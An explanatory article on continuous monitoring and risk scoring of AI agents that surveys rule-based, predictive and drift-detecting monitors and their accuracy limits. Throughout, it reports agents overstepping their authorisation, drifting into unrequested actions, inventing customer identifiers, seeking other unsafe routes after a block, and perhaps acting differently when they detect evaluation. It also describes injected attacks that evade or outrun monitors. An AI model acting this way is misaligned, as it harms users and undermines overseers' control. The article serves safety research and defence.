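# Continuous behavioural monitoring and real-time risk scoring of autonomous AI agents

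## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent and score its risk while it runs?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by taking actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. Each time the agent uses a tool, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request, such as "fetch this patient's latest potassium result", that other software carries out. Monitoring an agent means running a separate program or model that reads those calls and their results, judges them, and can raise an alarm or trigger a restriction. Engineers want agents monitored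 because an agent may take dozens of steps with nobody watching, and some steps, such as a payment or a drug order, are hard to reverse.

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to renew a patient's prescription for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium levels in the blood. The agent reads the patient's record, checks the latest potassium result, drafts the renewal order and messages the patient that it is on its way. Researchers use the term "observation" for what each call returns, such as the list of medicines, the laboratory value or a notice that the draft is saved.

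The full sequence of actions and observations is the agent's trajectory. The part that has happened so far is a prefix, and a live monitor never sees more than that. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, give a compact notation. If aᵢ is the action at step i and oᵢ the observation that came back, the prefix after t steps is

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)).

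The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the task x and on τₜ. A monitor G takes the same two inputs and returns a judgement, rₜ = G(x, τₜ). Once the agent has read the record and the potassium result, t is 2, and the monitor must return r₂ without information about whether an order will follow or at what dose.

An alarm leads to an intervention. It may be as mild as a warning on a clinician's screen, or it may hold the order for approval, block it, undo earlier steps or revoke the agent's permission to draft orders. The timing of the check matters. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's next action after the agent has chosen it and before it executes. If the check finds nothing wrong, the action goes ahead; otherwise a second component supplies corrective advice. In the clinic,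 this check would run after the agent has drafted the order and before the pharmacy receives it.

### Four questions about the same run

Designers build monitors to answer at least four different questions, and a monitor can do well on one and badly on the rest.

A monitor can check whether an agent's action breaks a rule. For example, a clinic might forbid an agent from ordering lisinopril unless it has first looked up a potassium result from the past twelve months. The monitor then needs a record of the agent's earlier actions, because the order itself doesn't show whether the lookup happened. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules of this kind on recorded tool calls. In one record, the agent searched a database, read an entry, obtained confirmation for a deletion and then deleted. The monitor did not flag this, because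 the approval came before the deletion. It did flag another record, in which the agent exported data without any logged approval.

A rule can also require an action. If the potassium result came back dangerously high and the agent closed the task without telling a clinician, it would have done nothing forbidden, but the patient would still be in danger. Feng and colleagues measured how often coding agents make such omissions in runs that pass their functional tests. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of runs left out a required safety step, while 30.00% contained a forbidden action. Another language model assigned those labels, so the exact split may be somewhat off, but a monitor that looks only for forbidden actions would miss many omissions.

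*Is the agent still doing the authorised task?* After renewing the lisinopril as asked, the agent notices that two other prescriptions are about to lapse, renews those too, and moves the patient's next appointment to fit. Its permissions may allow all of these extra steps, but nobody asked for them. This gradual departure from the task is called drift. A list of forbidden actions is a poor way to detect it, because whether a step is wrong depends on the original request.

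A monitor can also estimate how likely harm is later in the run. Suppose the only potassium result on file is fourteen months old and the agent has just opened the order form. It has broken no rule yet, but if past runs that began similarly often ended in an order without a fresh test, the monitor has grounds to warn now. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, makes the same distinction between classical monitoring, which checks the observed trace, and predictive monitoring, which estimates the chance of a future violation. The drawback of warning earlier is that some of the runs the monitor stops would have ended well. In this example, the agent may have been about to order the missing blood test.

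To judge how good this agent's record is, the clinic looks at all the earlier renewals. If the agent's last two thousand drafts needed three corrections, the clinic may reasonably give it different permissions from a newly installed agent, which has no such record.

### Risk scores and trust scores

Monitoring produces two kinds of score. A risk score applies to an action or a prefix and can change sharply from one step to the next. A trust score applies to an agent, changes with its observed record over many runs, and determines what the agent may do. The two can easily conflict. An agent with a spotless record over the past year can be in the middle of a dangerous renewal today, and a monitor that relaxed its checks because of the trust score could miss it. A trust score also loses much of its meaning if the vendor replaces the underlying model, since the record then describes a different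 system.

Risk scores need some unpacking too, because "risk" may mean likelihood, severity or a combination. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the classical engineering product for their benchmark of agents:

risk = P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation),

with severity set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. A monitor can apply the same product to a single prefix. The trouble is what the multiplication hides. A 2% chance of the gravest harm scores 0.02, and so does an 8% chance of the mildest, though no clinician would treat a possible cardiac arrest and a possible duplicate message as equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues ran into a version of this problem and left safety out of their overall reliability score, on the ground that an average can bury a rare catastrophe.

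### Stopping harm and finding it afterwards

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions while it is still working, early enough to change what it does. After-the-fact monitoring reviews the session once it has ended. If an agent renews prescriptions for a clinic, a nightly review of all renewals could find an order that went out without a potassium check. The clinic could then phone the patient, but the review would come too late to stop the order.

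A live monitor may still fire too late to be useful. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 1,931 recorded attacks in which planted instructions had turned an agent against its user. Their rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When they fired early, the median lead was one tool call. Software can act in that time, but a nurse who has to open and read the chart probably cannot, unless the system holds the action in the meantime.

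When a monitor fails to prevent an error, the remaining option is to undo it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrajAD* that a monitor should both detect an error and locate the step that caused it, so that the agent can roll back to that point and try again. This works for the draft order, which a clinician can delete, but not for the message once the patient has read it. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the public how far working systems can undo an agent's actions.

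### Why tests before release leave gaps

There are several reasons to doubt that a developer can test the renewal agent so thoroughly before release that nobody needs to watch it afterwards.

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each, and turned off random word sampling in the models that allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency remained low across all the models, including the newest. One successful test of the renewal task is therefore weak evidence that the agent will handle the next renewal correctly.

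The agent's environment also changes. Rabanser and colleagues point to migrated databases and altered data formats. In the clinic, a laboratory might start reporting potassium under a new code, so that the agent's lookup returns an old value. This problem long predates language models. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) observed that a program cannot be tested adequately in advance if it depends heavily on an environment that nobody has described precisely. They noted that even a formal proof about such a program rests on assumptions that someone should check while the program runs.

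Errors can also accumulate. If the agent misreads the dose in the record at its first step, the error passes into the order and then into the message, and each later step looks consistent with the one before. Attackers exploit the same property. Kekatos and colleagues cite a set of attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time by assembling the harm from calls that are harmless one by one. Testers can try many such sequences, but the number of possible sequences grows with every step and every possible observation. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) also note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that some models can detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

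### What the monitoring of agents inherited

Much of the vocabulary for monitoring agents comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science. Runtime verification examines a system's current execution, whereas model checking, an older technique, examines every possible execution of a model of the system. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) describes the trade-off as precise information about a run in exchange for limited coverage. This suits agents, since nobody can list all the executions of a language model. Runtime verification also provides a precedent for intervening in a run. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), the report of a European research network, classes a monitor's "reaction" as active when the monitor affects the execution of the monitored system.

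Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The verdict may be a probability, which allows for risk scores. For yes-or-no properties, they require three values: true, false and inconclusive. In the renewal example, one rule is "no order until the agent has looked up the potassium". The verdict is false if the agent orders first, true if it looks up the potassium first, and inconclusive until it does either. Once the verdict is true or false, nothing the agent does later can change it. Another rule is "tell a clinician about a high result at some point". The agent might still do this while the run continues, so the monitor can't return false until the run ends or a deadline passes. This makes omissions hard to catch in real time, however good the monitor is.

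Runtime verification needs someone to write down the property to be checked. Anomaly detection, a method from computer security, avoids this by learning what normal behaviour looks like and flagging departures from it, whereas misuse detection looks for known patterns of attack. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded the system calls, or requests to the operating system, that Unix programs made, and stored every distinct sequence of ten consecutive calls. The mail program sendmail produced 1,318 such sequences. They treated a new run as suspect if it produced many sequences that were not in the store. If a clinic did the same with renewals, a run that went from "read record" to "draft order" without a laboratory check would stand out, even if nobody had written a rule about it.

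The method's limits also apply to agents. Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour, because a program that runs out of disk space takes an unusual path without doing anything wrong. They also ignored the contents of each call, so an order for 10 mg of lisinopril would look identical to one for 100 mg. More seriously, they chose system programs because such programs do a narrow job in a stable way, and agents are less stable. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents pick similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order, so a store of normal sequences would have to be very large or would raise many false alarms.

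### How to read the accuracy figures

Papers on monitoring report a few standard measures. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 renewals, of which 20 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All runs | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
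- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), here about 0.38; it is high only when both are high.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering.

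AUC is not in the table because it describes the scores before anyone has picked an alarm threshold. The measures in the table, apart from the base rate, depend on that threshold.

Recall is nearly useless on its own, because a monitor that always fires has a recall of 100%. On recorded banking tasks, the rules of Kekatos and colleagues caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs. Across all four kinds of task in that collection, they caught 70.1% of successful attacks and fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. Precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in a clinic, because it depends on the base rate of attacks. No clinic will see as high a proportion of attacks as this collection, which has 6,680 attacked runs and 123 harmless ones.

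How often a monitor interrupts harmless work depends on whether its false-positive rate is measured per run or per step. A monitor that flags 5% of harmless *runs* interrupts one harmless renewal in twenty. If it flags 5% of harmless *steps*, and the errors are independent, it interrupts about 19% of harmless four-step renewals and about 92% of harmless fifty-step runs.

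## How does a monitor check rules or forecast a violation?

The most direct way to monitor an agent is to write down what it must not do and check each action against that list before the action runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent preparing to transfer money. The check is a set of true-or-false conditions, called predicates, which must all be true for the rule to apply. The enforcement is what the monitor does when the rule applies.

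Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers the example rule, which checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, enforces the rule by asking the user to confirm. The money goes through if Bob is the user's son, but the agent has to wait for the user's answer if it has picked a new employee who is also called Bob. Rules can also be enforced by stopping the run, carrying out a preset action, or telling the agent's language model about the violation so that it can plan a correction.

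The clinic's potassium rule has the same form. The trigger is the agent preparing to send a lisinopril order, the check is that the run so far contains no potassium result from the past twelve months, and the enforcement is to hold the order for a clinician. The check can look back over the run because predicates can use the user's request and the whole prefix as well as the next action. Wang and colleagues attached their monitor to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result returns, and when the agent declares the task finished. A rule at the last point could catch some omissions, such as the agent failing to report a dangerously high potassium result, though their experiments mostly concern hazardous actions.

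In simulated household tasks covering ten kinds of hazard, the agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions of a given kind, but with rules it carried out none of any kind. The rules also slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks it completed, from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight scenarios where Apollo, an autonomous driving system, had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey, every run complied when the rules were in place.

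The third test used a coding agent and 25 kinds of risky instruction, with 30 instructions of each kind. Wang and colleagues report that their rules caught over 90% of the risky code. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules fired on 333 of those attempts, or 79%. In two of the 25 categories the rules never fired, because the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rate is 91%. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel flaws, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing. The rules fired on only 3 of the 25 programs in that category. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs by hand and let 58 of the 333 run because they judged them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

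Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks. The zeros in the household test therefore show that the language can express the rules and that the software enforces them, but they are weak evidence about hazards nobody described in advance.

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so some were written by OpenAI's o1 model. Its household rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. One banned all pouring, which would stop the agent from watering a plant, and another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. For code, o1's rules caught 87.26% of the risky cases, but some covered only the sensitive files that had appeared in the examples. GuardAgent, a related system tested on a hospital database, also uses a language model to write its checks.

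Checking rules takes little time. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 10 seconds for the household agent and 25 seconds for the coding agent. That excludes the time a person needs to answer a request for confirmation.

### What happens to the task after a block

A rule can stop an agent's unsafe actions without helping it complete the user's task. In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic survey of 38 studies, and consider it the most consequential single-study finding in their field. They attribute the low completion rate to blocked agents looking for another unsafe route to the same goal.

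The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), gives a somewhat different picture. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop while another language model plays the customer. Company policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before changing anything and to get explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction. In one condition, the agent acted without review. In another, a verifier reviewed every proposed action and could send it back for revision. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with instructions to apply the policy. The study counted a success as safe only if the run contained no violations.

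| Model and setting | Success without verifier | Of which safe | Success with verifier | Of which safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

All four columns are percentages of all runs. The safe success rate (SSR) was already close to zero without a verifier, and blocking did not raise it much or lower it. Dantas and colleagues write in their evidence table that "Enforcement reduces SSR", but these figures do not support that wording.

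The 94% comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where nearly every successful run with the verifier still contained a violation, so the verifier must have missed violations. The great majority of this model's violations in the shop were invented identifiers. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. That run had no verifier, so the agent was not reacting to a blocked call. A model that reads only the text of a proposed call has trouble telling whether an identifier came from the customer, came from the database or was invented. Sah and colleagues propose an ordinary program that rejects any identifier missing from the earlier tool results. In the clinic, the program would refuse an order for a patient number that the agent had never retrieved.

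The agents also recovered poorly after a block, with Sah and colleagues reporting recovery rates from close to zero to 21%. These low rates partly reflect weak agents, which completed only 21.3% of runs that had neither a rejection nor a tool error. They completed 18.7% of runs with rejections alone and 7.7% of runs with both rejections and tool errors. Both models are small, and the researchers note that larger ones may recover differently. The effect on token use is clearer, since planning and verification together multiplied the number of tokens the agent processed by between 2.0 and 2.8.

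Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on one study of one benchmark. They also describe Agent-C, a system that avoids the problem by checking the agent's output against formal rules while the language model is still generating it, and steering the model towards a tool call that complies. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that how a monitor responds to a violation matters as much as detecting it. If the renewal agent tries to order lisinopril without a recent potassium result, a monitor that only rejects the order leaves the patient without the drug, but one that directs the agent to request a blood test gives it a way to complete the renewal.

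### Forecasting a violation from past runs

For some rules, a monitor that checks only for violations gives no warning until it is too late to comply. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates, at each step, how likely the run is to stay safe from then on. Its example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent puts water on to boil and is then asked to fetch a parcel from the porch. It breaks no rule by walking out, so such a monitor would raise no alert until the ten minutes were over, when the pot may already have boiled dry.

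Experts first choose a few predicates that matter for safety, here whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The monitor then reduces every concrete situation to a symbolic state, which is the combination of yes-or-no answers for these predicates. An agent on the porch four minutes after leaving a lit stove is in the state (yes, no, no), and so is an agent in the garden after seven minutes. Three predicates allow at most eight states, and (yes, no, yes) is the unsafe one.

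ProbGuard then uses recordings of past runs to count how often the agent moved from each symbolic state to each other state. In the paper's example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 16.85%. Together, these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

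Raw counts have an obvious weakness. If a dangerous transition is rare, the recordings may not contain it, and the chain would then treat it as impossible. ProbGuard corrects for this by adding a small constant α to the count of every transition that could physically happen:

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of possible destinations. With α = 1 and three possible destinations, the 31 moves out of 184 become 32/187, and a possible transition that never occurred gets 1/187, about half a per cent. Transitions that experts have ruled out, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination, stay at zero.

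#### A small chain by hand

An invented example chain has two ordinary states, S and R. In S, the agent is in the kitchen with the stove on. In R, it has left the kitchen with the stove still on. From S, the run finishes safely with probability 0.8 or moves to R with probability 0.2. From R, the agent returns to S with probability 0.5, finishes safely with probability 0.3 (for example, because someone else turns off the stove), or stays away too long with probability 0.2.

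Let p(S) and p(R) be the chances that the run never becomes unsafe, starting from each state. Then

p(S) = 0.8 + 0.2 × p(R)

p(R) = 0.3 + 0.5 × p(S).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p(S) = 0.86 + 0.1 × p(S), so p(S) = 0.86/0.9 ≈ 0.956, and p(R) ≈ 0.778. The monitor intervenes when the chance of staying safe drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it is silent in S and alerts as soon as the agent enters R, before the agent has broken any rule.

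In the same chain, roughly four early warnings in five would interrupt a run that was going to end well. Out of 1,000 runs that start in S, 200 enter R and set off the alarm, but only about 44 of those would have become unsafe without intervention. Fine-tuning the threshold doesn't help, because the score takes only one value per state. Any threshold between 0.778 and 0.956 gives the same alarms, a lower one gives no advance warning, and a higher one alerts from the first step.

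The example also shows why smoothing matters. If the developers had recorded only 30 runs of this agent, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of them ended badly. The raw counts would then put the chance of staying safe at 1 in both states, and the monitor would never alert. If those 30 runs included seven visits to R, with four returning to S and three finishing safely, smoothing would give a p(R) of about 0.89. That is too optimistic but still just below the threshold.

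#### Interventions and deadlines

ProbGuard can intervene in two ways. In the re-prompting mode, it adds a note to the agent's prompt with the rule at risk of being broken, the current symbolic state and the transition that looks dangerous. The agent may then, for example, turn off the stove before leaving, but the note doesn't force it to. In the halting mode, the monitor ends the run.

The method can also forecast an omission if the required action has a deadline. One traffic rule in the driving tests requires a car to stop within 100 time steps of seeing a yellow light and a stop line. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the chain for this rule. The countdown starts when the car sees the light and the line, resets if the car stops, and leads to a violation state if it reaches zero. The chance of missing the deadline is the chance of reaching that state, so the monitor can warn while there is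 still time to act. The same method could in principle apply to a clinic's rule that a clinician must be told about a high potassium result within an hour.

### What ProbGuard's experiments found

ProbGuard tests its method on the Apollo driving system and on a household agent, learning each chain from 30 recorded runs. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model, so the driving results are stronger evidence about the forecasting method than about language-model agents.

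With the threshold at 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its average warning times before a violation in the seven scenarios were 15.84, 13.41, 12.57, 6.22, 0.77, 0.34 and 0.01 seconds. The last three are too short for a person to respond. Stricter thresholds gave longer warnings, as much as 38.66 seconds at 0.7, but the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7 (the paper does not make clear whether the unit is a run or a law checked on a run). The 38.66 seconds therefore mean little, because a monitor that always raises an alarm will also raise one early when a violation is coming.

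The paper compares these times with those of REDriver, an older monitor that measures how close the car's current speed, distances and other signals are to breaking a law. ProbGuard usually warned earlier, although REDriver matched the 15.84 seconds at its strictest setting. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for REDriver, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

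| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.9 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.9 |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.1 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.3 |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.4 |

Re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline's completed tasks. The strictest halting mode cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent finished only about one task in ten. As one would expect from the small chain above, halting at 0.9 ends many runs that would have gone well.

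Dantas and colleagues report a completion rate of 80.4% with re-prompting, but the actual rate was 47.74%, which is 80.4% of an already low baseline. They also suggest that this kind of monitor avoids the problem of blocked agents because it warns the agent and leaves it free to choose. The table only partly supports this. Re-prompting clearly offered a better trade-off than halting at any threshold, but completion still fell by nearly 12 percentage points, and about 38% of the re-prompted runs ended safely but without completing the task. The warnings therefore prevented harm but did not, on balance, turn unsafe runs into completed tasks.

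ProbGuard adds little delay once its chain is built. Calculating a probability took 430 milliseconds, but each state has a fixed score, so the monitor can calculate all the scores beforehand and look them up. This cut the delay to less than 50 milliseconds for household chains with up to 32 states, and to about 100 milliseconds for the driving version. The developers report that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens than AgentSpec, but they give no unsafe rate for AgentSpec on the same household tasks, so it is still unclear whether forecasting prevents more harm than good rules do.

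### What the forecast assumes

ProbGuard depends on experts choosing the right predicates. The kitchen chain has no predicate for what is on the stove, so a pan of hot oil gets the same score as a pan of water. Drift such as reorganising the cupboards unasked also leaves the score unchanged, because it doesn't change the value of any of the three predicates. Adding predicates helps, but each new one can double the number of symbolic states, and the recorded runs then have to cover more transitions.

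It also assumes that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. ProbGuard's developers record the runs before deployment and do not update the chain afterwards. Like a trust score, the chain loses much of its meaning when the vendor replaces the language model, or when the environment changes, for example when a home gets a stove that switches itself off. Even without such changes, 30 runs are few. To be 95% confident that the estimated chance of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one, the developers calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household chains. For driving, a weaker form of the guarantee needs between 185 and 1,016. They acknowledge that their experiments fall short of this and say the aim was to test usefulness under realistic limits on data. An error of 0.1 is also large when the threshold is 0.9, because an estimate of 0.9 could then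 mean a true chance anywhere from 0.8 to 1.

The Markov property is the most questionable assumption for language-model agents. The chain gives the same score to an agent that has stepped out once and to one that has forgotten the stove twice in the same run, because both are in state R. But an agent's next action depends on everything in its context. In the clinic, an agent that misread the dose at its first step can later be in the same symbolic state as one that read it correctly. Developers can add a predicate such as "has forgotten the stove before", but only if they know which piece of history matters. ProbGuard acknowledges that its statistical guarantee does not cover this kind of error. The guarantee limits the error from having too few runs, and more runs will not fix a chain whose states leave out something important.

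### Risk as a hidden state

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a theoretical paper, treats risk as a hidden state that the monitor has to infer from the agent's behaviour over time, whereas ProbGuard reads its symbolic state directly from what the monitor can observe. CENTRY divides the hidden state into four parts. Three change slowly and represent the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. The fourth changes quickly and captures ordinary exchanges between the system and its surroundings, so that the monitor does not mistake one odd exchange for a lasting change.

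The monitor never holds a single value for these hidden quantities. It holds a probability distribution, which it updates after every interaction:

1. From its current belief, it predicts what the system will encounter and do next.
2. It observes the actual interaction, yₜ, and calculates a "surprise" score, −log P(yₜ), where P(yₜ) is the probability it had given to that interaction. An event it had thought 50% likely scores 0.7, and one it had thought 1% likely scores 4.6.
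3. It revises its belief about all four parts to account for what it saw, and turns the three slow ones into risk ratings between 0 and 1.
4. It chooses an intervention, cₜ, from the ratings. Possibilities include restricting a data source, reducing computing power, switching to a safer model or requiring human approval for risky decisions.
5. It adjusts its own model and carries the belief forward to the next time step.

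For each part of the hidden state z, the last step uses the formula

κₜ₊₁(z′) = ∫ p(z′ | z, yₜ, cₜ) qₜ(z) dz.

Here qₜ is the monitor's belief after the latest interaction, p describes how the hidden state tends to change, and κₜ₊₁ is the monitor's belief just before the next interaction.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the belief about model risk has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, and a strange interaction suggests a risk of 0.8, with a variance of 0.16 because a single interaction is weak evidence. Under the standard rule for combining two normal distributions, the new evidence gets a weight of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2, so the mean rises to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32 and the variance falls to 0.032. If the risk itself may have shifted a little, the monitor adds some uncertainty back, say 0.008, and starts the next round at 0.04. A second such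 interaction raises the mean to about 0.42, and a third to about 0.49. The rating thus changes modestly after one odd event but a lot after several in a row. An agent's earlier lapses still affect its rating, whereas ProbGuard's chain does not retain them unless a predicate records them.

Banerjee and Raju separate surprise from risk, much as Hofmeyr and colleagues separated normal behaviour from legal behaviour. A harmful action may be typical of the system. If the renewal agent has always ignored potassium results, its next unsafe order will not look unusual. The intervention therefore depends on the ratings rather than the surprise score. To connect behaviour with its causes, the monitor needs training examples in which someone has established whether the data, the hardware or the model was responsible. Banerjee and Raju suggest building these from controlled experiments, audits and incident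 investigations, but concede that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is at fault.

No experiment supports CENTRY so far. The paper offers mathematical proofs and an illustrative example, and its list of contributions includes no test on a running AI system. The proofs hold only under certain conditions. The main safety theorem bounds the probability that any of the three component risks exceeds its budget over T steps. To keep that probability below δ, the monitor's estimated probability of a breach must be small enough for every component at every step, with room left for error in the estimates. If δ is 5%, T is ten steps and the monitor divides the allowance evenly, each component gets 0.05/30 per step, or about 0.17%. The estimates would have to be accurate to within that margin, but the paper acknowledges that the quantity being estimated generally can't be observed.

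## How does a monitor notice that an agent has drifted from its task?

An agent can drift from its task through steps that each look reasonable. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it searches the private customer history and then a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it uses tools it has access to, with sensible arguments. A monitor can tell that these searches go too far only by comparing them with the original request, as with the clinic agent's unrequested renewals.

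Cao and colleagues studied this kind of drift with 648 simulated tasks, each with a permitted route that is sufficient but takes some effort, and a tempting shortcut that the task does not authorise. Six of the 13 models tested completed more than 90% of the tasks, and those six overstepped their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but it completed just 27% of the tasks, so it may have done too little to drift. Agents could generally avoid overstepping, since 86.18% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded without it, though a human check of 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in only 14. The rates measure how often agents take a planted shortcut, and Cao and colleagues warn against reading them as the frequency of drift in ordinary use.

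The kind of drift changes during a run. Agents mostly collected unnecessary data between 20% and 50% of the way through, and mostly enlarged the task or carried on past its end between 60% and 80%. A monitor therefore has to start early and keep watching after the work looks finished. Drift can also pass from one agent to another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents in a stock-trading simulation kept to their goal under pressure, but often adopted a weaker agent's drift when given its history to continue from.

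### How much a single step reveals

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect drift by scoring steps one at a time. The test used 108 pairs of short command-line runs. In each pair, one run did the task, while the other began the same way and then used only ordinary system tools to do something harmful, such as copying out data or deleting logs. Three language models scored every step on nine measures, including how complex the command was, how much it changed the system, and whether earlier results supported it. The best of the 27 combinations of model and measure had an AUC of 73.49%. The complexity measure was close to chance, at 47% to 56%.

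The researchers then had language models score the same runs on three other questions: whether each action fitted the agent's role, served the original goal and was based on evidence the agent had seen. They used a high value from each run as its overall score, and the AUC rose to between 97.45% and 98.86%.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. In the step-level test, every step of a drifting run counted as a positive case, including the harmless steps before the drift began. If half the steps came before the drift, even a perfect detector would score only 75%, because it could do no better than chance on that half. The later test compared whole runs, so it avoided this problem. The 73.49% is therefore weak evidence about how much a monitor can learn from a single step, though the email example still shows why a monitor needs to know the request and the history.

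### Trajectory Guard: does the plan fit the task?

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) looked for a small, fast model that could recognise a bad plan. Two simpler designs failed first. Both relied on embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Advani began by averaging the embeddings of all the steps in a plan and running standard outlier detectors on the result. The best of these reached an F1 of 0.69. Averaging makes an odd step harder to detect, because one such step in a ten-step plan moves the average only a tenth of the way towards that step. It also discards the order, so a plan that checks the potassium and then drafts the prescription looks the same as one that drafts the prescription first.

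The next design compared the plan with the task. Advani trained an embedding model to place each task close to its own plan and far from other plans, which raised F1 to about 0.82. The model can detect a plan that belongs to a different task, but it still ignores the sequence of steps. Training it on plans in one format also made it worse on plans in another.

The final model reads the steps in order and updates a running summary of 128 numbers after each one. Its training combines two aims:

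L = L(match) + 0.5 × L(rebuild).

The matching part moves the summary of a plan closer to the summary of its task and further from those of other tasks. In the rebuilding part, a second network tries to reconstruct the plan's steps from its summary alone. This network is trained only on good plans, so it should reconstruct a badly ordered one poorly. On a validation set, matching alone reached an F1 of 0.82, rebuilding alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92.

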